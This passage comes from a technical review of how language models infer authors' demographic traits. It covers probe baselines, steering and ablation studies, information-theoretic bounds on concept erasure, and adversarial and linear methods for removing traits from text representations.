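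For a property T measured on a scale, such as age in years, the floor is the share of its variance that the simple inputs O can explain:

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

The ceiling is the same quantity with the full input in place of O. For categories such as gender, Garg uses accuracy instead. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe could reveal nothing about a model's ability to infer age if the messages either stated the user's age outright or contained no clue to it. If every user wrote "I am 70", a simple word search would do as well as any method could. With no clues, no method could do better than guessing.

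Garg computed a baseline for Chen and colleagues' probes by training a classifier on the same conversations. The classifier used counts of short sequences of words and letters and had no access to Llama 2 Chat.

| Trait | Chance | Wording of whole conversation | Wording of user's turns only | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
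| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe scores within the floor's margin of error, and every control probe scores below the floor. The reading probe for gender scores 0.94, against a floor of 0.92 and a ceiling of 1, so it recovers (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92), or about a quarter, of the gap between floor and ceiling. Garg warns against taking such fractions seriously when the gap is this small, because a difference of a point or two changes them completely.

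The classifier partly learned how a particular model writes. When Garg trained it on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama 2 Chat's, its accuracy dropped to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status. The released data had no Llama 2 Chat conversations for education.

This undermines the probes' accuracy as evidence that Llama 2 Chat forms a picture of its user. The role-playing models were instructed to make the trait show in the conversation, so a probe could succeed on a model that had merely preserved the words, because the probe could combine the clues. Chen and colleagues took the higher accuracy in later layers as a sign that the probes were not just picking up the raw text, but a classifier given only the text does about as well as a probe on the best layer.

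Garg's result doesn't show that the model fails to represent its user, since a model that did so perfectly would also score close to 1 on these conversations. It also doesn't undermine the steering results, because the floor limits what we can conclude from reading a representation, while steering tests what happens when researchers change it.

Other published probes did better against their baselines. Garg reexamined probes that researchers had trained on number comparisons to separate true statements from false ones. The probes were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish–English translation, while a classifier trained on the wording of the number comparisons was at chance. A trait probe that worked on a new kind of text would be much better evidence than one tested on more role-play like its training data.

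### Miso soup and clothing design

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, came closer to this kind of test. They built 14,000 conversations from templates, which let them control what each user revealed. Each user began with an introduction that either stated a trait ("I am a 16-year-old") or revealed none, then asked six times for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or other people's jokes about the user's character. The topics were either neutral, such as bread and water, or stereotypical of some group, such as miso soup for Asian people and beer for men. In some conversations, the stereotype conflicted with the stated trait, as when a man asked about designing clothes. They tested three models: Google's Gemma 2 9B, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 7B.

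The researchers trained their probes only on the introductions and included "no information" as a possible answer. A classifier learns nothing about miso soup from the wording of "Hello, I'm an Asian woman", so Garg's objection is much weaker here. After conversations on stereotypically Asian topics, the probe for Gemma classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral ones. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero.

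These probes, like Chen and colleagues' reading probes, work on the model's state after a sentence such as "I think the race of this user is", which may prompt a guess the model would not have made while recommending soup. "Miso soup" and "Asian" also often occur together in training text, so the topic could push the state towards "Asian" even if the model has attributed nothing to the user.

Models often retained a trait that they didn't state when asked. When users had given their gender and then discussed neutral topics, the probe could still detect it at the end of 94.4% of Gemma's conversations. Gemma named it in only 14.8% of its answers to the question "What is my gender?" Across all three models, most of the answers that did not give the correct group were refusals or named no group.

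Asking models directly about a user's traits was also a poor way to detect stereotyping. When users had said nothing about themselves, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of their answers. But when a user who had discussed stereotypically Asian topics asked for a story about a festival from their culture, Llama described Korean street food and K-pop.

Steering corrected some of these mistakes. In conversations where men discussed stereotypically female topics, OLMo named the right gender in 0.4% of its answers to the direct question. Steering it towards "male" raised this to 52.4%. For indirect requests, such as writing a social media profile with the user's pronouns, the figure rose from 32.2% to 83.0%. This is evidence that the model uses its internal representation of the user's gender when it answers.

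The researchers also tried pushing the state towards "no information" when users had stated nothing about themselves, which is the closest any of these experiments comes to removing the model's inference about the user. This mostly failed. After stereotypically Hispanic topics, Llama mentioned Hispanic people in 34.3% of its answers to indirect questions without the push and 42.0% with it, possibly because the probe learned "no information" from bare greetings. Pushing towards a bare greeting may not cancel the effect of six rounds of stereotyped topics.

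Neplenbroek and colleagues did not measure the models' general ability after steering. They chose the steering strength by looking at the quality of the output, and scored only which groups the answers mentioned. Gemma could still write a competent story about a gardener called Michael at the strength they chose for it, but at the highest strength in their examples it repeated "tells him he will be a" over and over. A model could lose some comprehension well before its output became that bad, and these tests wouldn't detect the loss.

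### Removing a stereotype but keeping recognition

Switching off parts of a model is a more direct way to find out what it depends on. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tried this on Gemma 2 9B to see whether they could remove bias without also removing the ability to recognise demographic groups. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates a model's state into a long list of features. Only a few features are active at once, and people can often tell what each responds to. Setting a feature to zero is called ablating it.

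The model had to assign a race or gender to each of 400 names, a task with correct answers, and to each of 41 jobs, which should have no particular race or gender. It also had to say what education each job required. The researchers measured bias in the job tasks by Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ P(c) log [P(c) / R(c)], summed over the categories c

P is the share of the model's answers in each category, and R is the target share. For race and gender, R was an even split, and for education it came from US labour statistics. A lower score means less bias.

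They chose features to ablate mainly by attribution, which picks those that contribute most to the probability of the model's answer, or by correlation, which picks those most active when a particular group is present. Ablating the top attribution features from the race-and-names task reduced racial bias about jobs by 34.2%, and accuracy on names fell by only 2.1%. The equivalent ablation for gender reduced bias by 6.1% and raised accuracy by 0.8%, though the bias in most jobs barely changed.

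The accuracy check matters because a model that assigned groups to jobs at random would look perfectly unbiased. Removing the correlation features from the race-and-jobs task failed this check, lowering accuracy on names by 14.5%, and hardly reduced the bias. Some ablations of features that both methods had picked left accuracy intact but increased racial bias by more than 95%.

For education, the opposite method worked better. Removing correlation features reduced the bias by 30.7%, but removing attribution features increased it by 75.5%, because the model shifted towards answering "Bachelor's" regardless of the job.

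The top attribution features responded mostly to formal and technical language, not to mentions of demographic groups. That may be why ablating them weakened a stereotype and left recognition almost intact. The result is encouraging for people who want to limit how a model uses traits without stopping it from inferring them. But the model was sorting names and job titles from a list, not interpreting what an author had written. An ablation that reduced accuracy by 14.5% showed that the model needed those features to recognise groups from names. Recognising a group from a name is close to trait inference, so this is not evidence about whether comprehension needs trait inference.

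### A user in 128 numbers

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (posted September 2026), Holmov, Huang and colleagues tried to isolate what a model infers about its user in a form that researchers could read and edit. They covered 13 attributes, including gender, continent, education, income and mood. They use "beliefs" to mean the probabilities the model assigns to the answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, which may be wrong about the actual person.

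Their method uses two copies of the same model. One reads a conversation, and a trained filter compresses its state from 4,096 numbers to 128. The other receives only a question about the user, not the conversation, and a second filter adds the 128 numbers to its state. Training adjusts both filters until the second copy gives the same answers as a model that has read the conversation. Information about the user can reach the second copy only through the 128 numbers, so they must contain whatever it needs to answer.

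The researchers trained the filters on about 50,000 conversations, a mix of real chats and adversarial prompts. They then edited the 128 numbers, for example by adding the average difference between users the model had classed as female and those it had classed as male. In Llama 3.1 8B, this changed 78% of the targeted answers. An equally large edit based directly on the model's full state changed 21%, and a random one changed 13%. The advantage over the full-state edit was smaller in the other two models, at 23 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B and 13 for Qwen3 8B.

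Training had optimised the filters to control these multiple-choice answers, which partly explains the filters' success on them. The open-ended examples are better evidence that the model uses the traits, because edits also changed a story's main character and a film recommendation although the user's request stayed the same. In a separate test, changing the model's estimate of the user's intentions affected how often it refused requests.

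However, an edit aimed at one attribute also changed an average of 37% of the answers about the other 12. So if a researcher edited the model's representation of a user's continent and the model then interpreted a sentence differently, the continent might not be the cause.

Holmov and colleagues also built probes like those of Neplenbroek and colleagues, training them on prompts that began with an explicit cue about the user. For Llama, these probes scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts. They scored only 0.43 at predicting the model's guesses about users in natural conversations, compared with 0.70 for probes trained on such conversations. A probe that detects "I'm a woman" may therefore miss much of what a model infers from ordinary chat, so the readings from the miso soup conversations are less certain evidence of what models infer about real users.

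### Evidence of use and evidence of need

Experiments that don't change a model's internal states can't show whether its estimate of the user causes its behaviour. In *Evaluating LLM Adaptation to Sociodemographic Factors*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models either a user's profile or a conversation about careers that implied the same traits, then asked them survey questions about workplace values. Most models' answers varied with the user's traits, especially age and education. The models could have produced this pattern by linking particular words in the conversation directly to particular answers.

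The experiments on internal states differ in what they changed and what they measured:

| Work | What the researchers changed | What they measured | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Pushed the state towards a group | Whether the advice suited that group | Use |
| Garg | Nothing inside the model | Whether probes beat a classifier that sees only the wording | The evidence that a trait is represented |
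| Neplenbroek and colleagues | Pushed the state towards the stated group or "no information" | Which groups the answers mentioned | Use |
| Shan and Mueller | Set features to zero | Bias about jobs and accuracy on names | Use, and need for recognising groups |
| Holmov and colleagues | Edited a compressed description of the user | Guesses about the user, refusals and open-ended answers | Use |

None of these experiments measured whether the model correctly understood what a writer meant, so they do not test whether comprehension needs trait inference. Adding a comprehension test to the steering experiments would not have been enough, because steering towards a group replaces the model's estimate of the writer's traits rather than removing it. If a model steered towards "American" misreads a British review, it may have done so only because it was given the wrong nationality.

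Ablation is closer to the test proposed earlier, in which researchers disrupt a model's estimate of dialect and measure its comprehension. They could try to remove the estimate with full erasure methods, which aim to leave nothing for a probe to find. They would need to check that the estimate was gone, because pushing models towards "no information" sometimes made them mention the group more often.

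It is also hard to say what a model without an estimate of the user's traits should look like. Researchers could replace each user's description with the average of all users, but that average is not neutral. Holmov and colleagues' probes classified the three models' average user as a male, middle-income European, though with low confidence. A model that treated every reviewer as European might interpret "quite good" correctly when British reviewers wrote it and misread it when Americans did. Researchers would therefore have to report the scores for British and American writers separately. If the model misread only the Americans, it might be applying the European estimate to everyone rather than working without one.

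## What must be lost, in theory, when a trait is removed

If a model understands language less well after researchers erase a trait from its representations, the cause may be a clumsy method rather than the loss of the trait. Information theory helps separate these explanations by showing how much information even a perfect method would have to destroy. This amount can be surprisingly small, and in some cases a model can remove every trace of a writer's origin from its answers and still get them all right.

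### Measuring information in bits

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about a variable before observing it. If X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero. Suppose a friend looks at a fair coin and calls out the result, but gets it wrong one time in ten. A listener who hears "heads" is then 90% sure that the coin shows heads, and the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. This is the conditional entropy of the coin given the call. The call has removed the other 0.53 bits, which is the mutual information between the two:

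I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Mutual information is the same in both directions, and it is zero only when the two variables are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help in guessing the other. In the earlier restaurant review example, spelling matched the writer's origin 95% of the time, so it carried 0.71 of the one bit needed to tell British writers from American ones.

The mutual information between a text and a trait limits how much the text can help anyone guess the trait, whatever method they use. Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014) proved in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel* that, for any bounded measure of error, seeing the text improves an observer's guesses by at most a constant times the square root of the mutual information. When the mutual information is zero, seeing the text doesn't improve anyone's guesses.

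### At most one bit for a two-valued trait

Let X be the representation of a text, A the author's trait, Z a cleaned version of the representation, and Y the answer to a question about what the author meant. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Basu Roy Chowdhury et al., 2025) works out how much of X can survive in Z if Z carries no information about A.

There are two ways to split up the information that Z carries about X and A together:

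I(Z;X) + I(Z;A | X) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;X | A)

The cleaner works only from the representation, so Z can't reveal anything about A to someone who already has X. This makes the second term on the left zero. Perfect erasure makes I(Z;A) zero as well, which leaves

I(Z;X) = I(Z;X | A) ≤ H(X | A)

The inequality holds because Z can't remove more uncertainty about X than remains once A is known. Since H(X | A) equals H(X) − I(X;A), perfect erasure must destroy at least I(X;A), all the information the representation carried about the trait. That amount can't exceed the trait's entropy, so it is at most one bit for a trait with two values and about 3.2 bits for a trait with nine.

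One bit sounds negligible. A representation with a million equally likely values contains about 20 bits, so it could lose one and keep 19. But the bound limits only how much information survives, and a reader also needs the right information to survive. The following example, which adapts one from Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, has four equally common kinds of restaurant review and two ways of cleaning them:

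| Spelling and phrase | Writer | Opinion | Cleaned by opinion | Cleaned by wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "colour", "quite good" | British | Lukewarm | Lukewarm | "Quite good" |
| "colour", "very good" | British | Liked it | Liked it | Another phrase |
| "color", "quite good" | American | Liked it | Liked it | "Quite good" |
| "color", "okay" | American | Lukewarm | Lukewarm | Another phrase |

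The original reviews contain two bits, one of which is the writer's origin. Each method keeps one bit and reveals nothing about the origin, so both reach the bound exactly. Cleaning by opinion keeps everything a reader wants to know. Cleaning by wording amounts to deleting the spelling and noting whether "quite good" appears. This doesn't help the reader, because half of the reviews with that phrase are lukewarm, and so are half of those without it.

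The bit that survives cleaning by wording is useful only to someone who already knows the writer's origin. This matters for methods that measure success by reconstruction. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) trains a cleaner partly by checking whether a second network can rebuild the original representation from the cleaned version plus the trait. Cleaning by wording would pass this check perfectly, because "British" and "quite good" together identify a single kind of review. One of the paper's proofs rules out such mix-ups with an assumption that holds, for instance, if no two possible contents are equally common.

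### When the bound is out of reach

The derivation assumes only that the cleaner has no information about the trait apart from the representation. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues need further assumptions to reach the bound. They assume that there are finitely many possible representations, that these outnumber the trait's values, and that no representation occurs in two groups, so each one reveals the trait perfectly. Their cleaner relabels each group's representations to match a shared set. It reaches the bound if the groups' distributions are identical apart from the labels. Otherwise it still erases the trait but loses more of the other information.

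Real texts often reveal a trait imperfectly, and the bound can then greatly overstate how much information a cleaner can keep. Suppose a reader sees only the spelling, which matches the writer's origin 95% of the time. The spelling carries one bit, of which 0.71 concerns the origin, so the bound would allow a cleaner to keep 0.29. But the cleaner has to discard the whole bit, because if it treated "colour" and "color" differently at all, some outputs would be more common among writers of one origin than among writers of the other.

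*Information Extraction Under Privacy Constraints* (2015) gives a condition for any information to survive when no leakage is allowed, and *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy* (Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar, 2026) gives a version for the information a particular task needs. Roughly, there must be a way to shift probability among the possible texts that changes the likely answer but not the likely trait. The two spellings allow no such shift. In the example with four reviews, making "colour, very good" more common and "colour, quite good" less common changes the likely opinion without affecting the likely origin.

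Engineers may also accept a small leak in return for keeping more of the text. Makhdoumi and colleagues named this trade-off the privacy funnel. For each amount of information u that has to survive, the problem is to find the cleaner that leaks least:

minimise I(Z;A) subject to I(Z;X) ≥ u

One way to keep 1.5 of the two bits in the restaurant reviews is to pass on three-quarters of the reviews unchanged and blank out the rest, which leaks 0.75 bits about the writer's origin. A better method is to pass on half of the reviews unchanged and only the opinion from the other half, which also keeps 1.5 bits but leaks only 0.5. *Principal Inertia Components and Applications* (Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2017) shows that when u bits are kept, the smallest possible leak always lies between u − H(X | A), or zero if that is negative, and u × I(X;A) / H(X). In the example, these limits are 0.5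 and 0.75 bits. Either limit can be the smallest possible leak, depending on how the trait and the text are related.

### Groups that give different answers

The perfect erasure bound covers all the information in a representation. A theorem in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) is more relevant to comprehension because it concerns the number of wrong answers. It applies to yes-or-no questions and depends on each group's base rate, the share of the group for which the right answer is yes.

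Suppose that 60% of British reviews and 40% of American reviews are lukewarm. A reader who understood every review would answer "lukewarm" for 60% of the British ones and 40% of the American ones, so the answers would not be invariant. To make them invariant, the reader has to answer "lukewarm" equally often for both groups. Call that share q. If 60% of British reviews are lukewarm and the reader says so for a share q, the reader must be wrong about at least |0.6 − q| of them. For American reviews, the error rate is at least |q − 0.4|. Whatever value q has, these two distances add up to at least the distance between 0.6 and 0.4, so the two error rates sum to at least 0.2. In general, for base rates b₀ and b₁,

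error₀ + error₁ ≥ |b₀ − b₁|

The reader can divide the mistakes between the two groups in different ways. With q at 0.5, it can get 10% of each group's reviews wrong. With q at 0.6, it can get every British review right and 20% of the American ones wrong. No method can do better, even with access to every writer's origin. If both base rates are 0.5, invariance forces no mistakes.

Zhao and Gordon point out that overall accuracy can hide the damage. If one review in 20 is American, a reader whose mistakes all fall on American reviews can misread a fifth of them and still be wrong only 1% of the time overall.

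The minimum falls if the rule allows some difference between the groups. If the reader may say "lukewarm" up to ten percentage points more often for British reviews than for American ones, the minimum sum of the error rates is only 0.1. Actual errors can be much higher than the minimum. Zhao and Gordon trained networks to predict from US census records whether people earned at least $50,000 a year, which was true of 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women. With no attempt at invariance, the error rates for men and women summed to 0.275. The strongest pressure towards invariance cut the difference in how often the network predicted a high income from 18.9 percentage points to 2.8. The sum of the error rates rose to 0.360, compared with a theoretical minimum of 0.169.

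Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, translated the result into bits. They assume that the text settles both the answer and the trait, and that each has two values. The most information about the answer that an invariant representation can then keep is

H(Y) − |b₀ − b₁| × H(A)

With base rates of 0.6 and 0.4 and groups of equal size, this is 1 − 0.2 × 1, or 0.8 bits. The cleaner can reach it by adding a third label, "unclear", and giving it to a random third of the lukewarm British reviews and a random third of the favourable American ones. Each group then has 40% of its reviews labelled "lukewarm", 40% "liked it" and 20% "unclear", so no one can infer origin from the label. A reader who guesses on the unclear reviews will be right 90% of the time overall.

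Zhao and colleagues also calculated that the smallest leak that allows perfect accuracy is I(A;Y), the information the answers carry about the trait. With the same base rates, this is only 0.03 bits. Someone who saw only the reviewers' opinions could guess their origin correctly 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Removing this remaining information would mean getting one review in ten wrong, so perfect invariance can sacrifice much more accuracy than near-invariance.

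Once a trait is removed from a text, readers can't use the text to answer questions about the trait itself. For example, verb endings in a Slovak diary entry may mark the narrator as a woman, but if someone erases gender from the entry, a reader can no longer learn the narrator's gender from it.

### Using a trait and then discarding it

These results offer a way to read "quite good" correctly without revealing where the reviewer comes from. A reader can use the spelling to work out that the reviewer is British, conclude that "quite good" is lukewarm, and pass on only the word "lukewarm". Cleaning by opinion does this. Similarly, when a Glaswegian writes that the "close" is dirty, a translator can write in French that the stairwell is dirty. The translator needs the dialect to find the meaning, but the translation doesn't have to reveal that the writer is from Glasgow.

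If the two groups are equally likely to be lukewarm, the opinions the reader passes on are independent of origin, so no information about opinions is lost. Zhao and colleagues give this as one of their two extreme cases, the other being a question about the trait itself. The optimal cleaner can therefore use information about the trait. It may have to interpret the text before removing that information, and in the restaurant example it can't interpret the text without the spelling.

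A rule that requires invariant answers can avoid errors only if both groups have the same base rate in the texts it covers. In the original calculation, "quite good" was lukewarm from 80% of British writers and 10% of American ones. A rule covering only the "quite good" reviews would force the two groups' error rates to sum to at least 70%, an average of at least 35% if the groups are the same size. It might force no errors if it covered all restaurant reviews, because Americans who are lukewarm about a restaurant say so in other words, and the overall base rates could therefore be equal.

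A chatbot has to recover much more than a single opinion, and the content of a message is often evidence about its author. Suppose that 3% of British messages and 0.1% of American ones are about a train to Leeds. If a chatbot must label messages as being about a train to Leeds equally often for both groups, and never wrongly labels a message that way, it has to miss at least 29 of every 30 British messages about one. Its overall accuracy could still be above 98%, but this would not count as understanding the messages. Discarding the dialect after use wouldn't help, because the meaning itself is evidence of where the author probably lives.

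### Forbidding the intermediate step

A reader that uses an author's origin and then discards it satisfies a rule that its answers must not vary with origin, but breaks a rule against inferring origin. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this difference with a shop that advertises baby products to customers whose purchases suggest that they are pregnant. To disguise this, the shop also sends the advertisements to customers who are not pregnant and who never look at advertisements. Whether a customer receives the advertisements is now unrelated to pregnancy, but the shop still infers pregnancy and acts on it.

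Datta and colleagues proved that no definition of this kind of hidden use can meet four reasonable conditions if it relies only on a system's inputs and outputs. One condition is that the verdict shouldn't change when a system calculates a trait from other data instead of receiving it directly. Another is that a system whose inputs are all unrelated to the trait can't be using it. They therefore define use by what happens inside the program, where some step must be strongly associated with the trait and also affect the output. Outsiders who see only a chatbot's answers could not enforce a rule based on this definition.

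The definition counts a step as a stand-in for a trait only if each predicts the other. A whole message may reveal that its author is British, but knowing that somebody is British doesn't reveal what they wrote, so the message doesn't count as a stand-in for nationality. Without this requirement, almost any use of text would break the rule.

Spelling is a harder case, because spelling and nationality predict each other fairly well. Datta and colleagues measure association by dividing mutual information by joint entropy, which gives 0 for unrelated variables and 1 for perfect stand-ins. Spelling that matches origin 95% of the time scores 0.55. A rule with a threshold of 0.5 would forbid a reader to let "colour" affect how they interpret "quite good", even if they never estimate the writer's nationality. A threshold of 0.6 would allow it. Datta and colleagues also let people judge whether a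 particular use is appropriate, so a regulator could allow spelling to influence an interpretation but not a loan decision.

In the example with four equally common reviews, a reader who couldn't use the spelling would still understand "very good" and "okay", but would have to guess at "quite good", and so would be right 75% of the time. A reader who used the spelling and then discarded it would always be right, so the loss comes entirely from forbidding the intermediate step. The ban would also stop the answers from being invariant. Only British writers say "very good" in this example and only Americans say "okay", so a reader who guessed at "quite good" in the same way for both groups would answer "liked it" 50 percentage points more often for British reviews than for American ones.

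### A trait that is partly entangled with the content

In the examples so far, meaning has been either independent of the trait or tied to it by a fixed difference in base rates. Simai and colleagues ran a simulation that varied the connection gradually, using random numbers in place of text. Each example had three hidden numbers, standing for the content, and a trait with four equally common values. The trait depended only on the first hidden number, with a strength that the researchers set between 0 and 1. At 0 the trait was unrelated to that number, and at 1 it was the quarter of the distribution that the number fell into.

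A fixed network combined the hidden numbers and the trait into a representation of 16 numbers. The researchers then trained a cleaner to compress this to four numbers, with one penalty for failing to reconstruct the original and another for any dependence on the trait. For each of nine strengths, they trained a new cleaner on 6,000 examples and tested it on 2,000.

The probes could recover the trait from the original representation, but with the cleaned one their accuracy was close to chance (25%) at every strength. They could still recover the second and third hidden numbers almost perfectly. Only the first number became harder to recover as its connection with the trait grew stronger, and most of the information about it survived up to a strength of 0.5. Even at full strength, a cleaner could in principle keep the number's position within its quarter. That would be little help to a reader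 who didn't know which quarter, just as "quite good" is hard to interpret for a reader who doesn't know the writer's dialect.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to remove a trait without damaging unrelated content. But the simulation kept the entangled part of the signal separate from the rest, so the cleaner could leave two numbers alone. In language, one word can be evidence of both the author's dialect and opinion. Simai and colleagues' guarantees also assume that the trait is independent of everything else in the text, which is false of most human writing. They acknowledge that without this independence, no method can both fully preserve the content and fully erase the trait.

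### What the theorems prove about comprehension

Removing every trace of an author's trait from a representation must remove some information, provided that the original revealed anything about the trait. But the lost information may be only the trait itself, so it does not follow that any suppression must degrade comprehension. The loss matters for profiling the author, but not necessarily for telling whether they liked the restaurant they reviewed.

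Removing a trait does not always force a reader to give wrong answers. A reader whose answers reveal nothing about the author's origin can still get every one right if the right answers are equally common in both groups. If they are not, hiding the author's origin forces some mistakes, and Zhao and Gordon's bound gives the minimum. The claim that inferring traits is inseparable from understanding language is therefore strongest for a rule that covers everything a reader reports about a text, because people from different places and of different ages write about different things.

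The theorems limit what a cleaned representation or a set of answers can contain, whether the reader produced them by estimating the author's dialect or by linking spellings and phrases directly to meanings. They therefore don't show whether a reader could understand every text without inferring its author's traits at any stage. They also assume a cleaner built with knowledge of how texts, traits and meanings are related. A real cleaner has to learn this from limited data, often without information about the questions readers will ask, so it can lose much more than the theoretical minimum.

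## What removing traits from text representations has cost in experiments

Researchers have mostly tested methods for removing traits in the same way. They apply the method to a model's text representations, then train a new probe to measure leakage, which is how far above chance the probe can still predict the trait. They also check how well a classifier can still do some task using the cleaned representations. Both scores matter because blanking out every text would reduce leakage to zero but also remove the information the task needs.

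### Training against an adversary

An early and common method, adversarial training, uses three networks. An encoder turns each text into a representation, a classifier uses the representation for a task such as judging sentiment, and an adversary uses it to guess the author's trait. After each batch of texts, training adjusts the classifier and the adversary to make both more accurate. It adjusts the encoder to improve the classifier's answers and worsen the adversary's guesses. The encoder's training minimises

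L(task) − λ × L(adversary)

where each L measures a network's errors and λ sets how much the adversary's errors count. If the adversary ends up guessing at chance, the trait seems to be gone.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether adversarial training really removed demographic traits from text representations. They used tweets labelled as African American English or standard American English, treating dialect as a proxy for the author's race. They also used tweets by 436 people whose age and gender annotators had looked up. The tasks were to judge whether a tweet was positive or negative, and whether it had mentioned another user. Each group and each answer was equally common, so guessing would be right half the time.

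In the test with race and sentiment, the adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a fresh classifier, with the same design as the adversary, on the same tweets. It predicted race 56.0% of the time, and a similar test on tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training gave 59.7%. Fresh classifiers also beat chance in the other three tests:

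| Task and trait | Trait accuracy, no adversary | Trait accuracy, after adversarial training | Task accuracy, no adversary | Task accuracy, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% | 72.5% |

Training had hidden the trait from one particular adversary without removing it. Some of the remaining cues were rare words. Tweets that newly trained classifiers repeatedly labeled correctly included spellings such as "Bestfrand", and training has few chances to adjust how the encoder represents a word that seldom appears.

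Using five adversaries at once reduced the accuracy of predicting race to 54.8%, but it also reduced sentiment accuracy to 63.8%. With ten, the encoder never learned to classify sentiment.

When the sentiment encoder was trained without an adversary, a classifier using its representations predicted race correctly 64.5% of the time, compared with 83.9% for a network trained directly to predict race from these tweets. The classifier's advantage over chance was less than half the network's, so judging sentiment in this way apparently doesn't require keeping most of the evidence of dialect.

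### Overlearning

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, argued that the problem might be more basic, because a model trained for one task can also learn to recognise attributes that the task doesn't involve. They called this "overlearning". For example, they trained networks to tell men's faces from women's using faces of only one race. A classifier using these networks' representations could still sort new faces into four races with about 61% accuracy, compared with 42.5% for always choosing the most common race. Adversarial training could not have prevented this, because the training data contained no differences in race for an adversary to learn from.

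In the two text experiments, the attribute to remove was which person had written the text. One model predicted age from tweets by 151 people, and the other predicted star ratings from Yelp reviews by 137 people.

On the tweets, adversarial training lowered the accuracy of identifying the author only from 38.5% to 34.3%, while the accuracy of predicting age fell from 76.2% to 58.0%. On the reviews, author accuracy fell from 33.1% to 27.3%, compared with 15.9% for always naming the most frequent reviewer, and rating accuracy fell by just one point. Song and Shmatikov then trained another network to convert the cleaned representations back into approximations of uncensored ones, which raised author accuracy on the reviews to 31.4%, reversing most of the drop.

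Song and Shmatikov conclude in their abstract that overlearning is intrinsic for some tasks, but in their conclusion they say only that it "may be intrinsic". The tweets are poor evidence for the stronger claim because the dataset gives each person a single age label, so a representation that revealed nothing about the author could reveal nothing about age either. Song and Shmatikov report only a weak statistical association between author and age, which is hard to reconcile with labels assigned by person. The Yelp test is fairer because one person can give different ratings, but it shows only that the method failed to remove the author's identity and reduced accuracy little, not that the task requires that identity.

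Two years later, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues reported much better results for broad traits in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021). Their method, Adversarial Scrubber, adds a small scrubber network between the BERT encoder and the classifier. Training adjusts the encoder and the scrubber to make the adversary as uncertain as possible about the trait, rather than as wrong as possible. If the adversary were always wrong about a trait with two values, anyone could recover the trait by reversing its guesses.

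On the tweets labelled for gender, the Scrubber reduced leakage, the probe's accuracy above chance, from 18.5 points to 0.8, with no loss in mention detection. For age, leakage fell from 10.1 points to 4.7, and mention detection fell by 0.1 points. Removing both traits at once caused no measurable loss either. Race was harder to remove, with leakage falling from 31.2 points to 8.2 and sentiment accuracy from 76.4% to 72.9%.

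These results contradict Song and Shmatikov less than they seem to, since placing someone in one of two groups is very different from picking them out of 137 people. Song and Shmatikov recommended that regulators focus on how people apply models, because it may be impossible to control what the models learn. The Scrubber's results weaken that argument for age and gender, but less so for dialect, the trait most closely tied to word choice.

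### Removing directions

Linear methods edit a model's representations without changing the model itself. A linear classifier predicts a trait from a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation, and the weights define a direction. Iterative nullspace projection, the method in *Null It Out* (2020), trains such a classifier and then removes that direction from every representation, so that the weighted sum no longer varies. One round is rarely enough because a new classifier can often predict the trait from a different weighted sum, so the method repeats these steps, deleting more of the representation each time.

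*LEACE* (2023) replaced the repetition with a single calculation. The researchers proved that a linear classifier, trained with any of the usual error measures, does no better than one that ignores the text exactly when every group has the same average representation. They then worked out the smallest edit that makes the averages equal:

x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here x is a representation and μ is the average representation over all texts. W rescales the representation so that it varies equally in every direction, P picks out the part correlated with the trait, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. For a trait with two values, the edit removes only one direction.

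The researchers tried this on a collection of short biographies labelled with the subject's gender and one of 28 professions. After the edit, linear classifiers could predict gender from BERT's representations no better than chance, and accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

But equal averages don't hide a trait from every classifier. Suppose a cleaned representation is a single number that is 0 for every American text, 3 for a quarter of British texts and −1 for the rest. Both groups average 0, but a classifier that guesses "American" at 0 and "British" otherwise will always be right. Even the order of the numbers is informative, since a British text ranks below an American one three times out of four. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes this problem with rankings and distinguishes erasure across all texts from erasure within each class of a task. For example,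 an eraser could equalise the averages for British and American reviews overall but leave a difference among the lukewarm ones.

### Removing grammar from a language model

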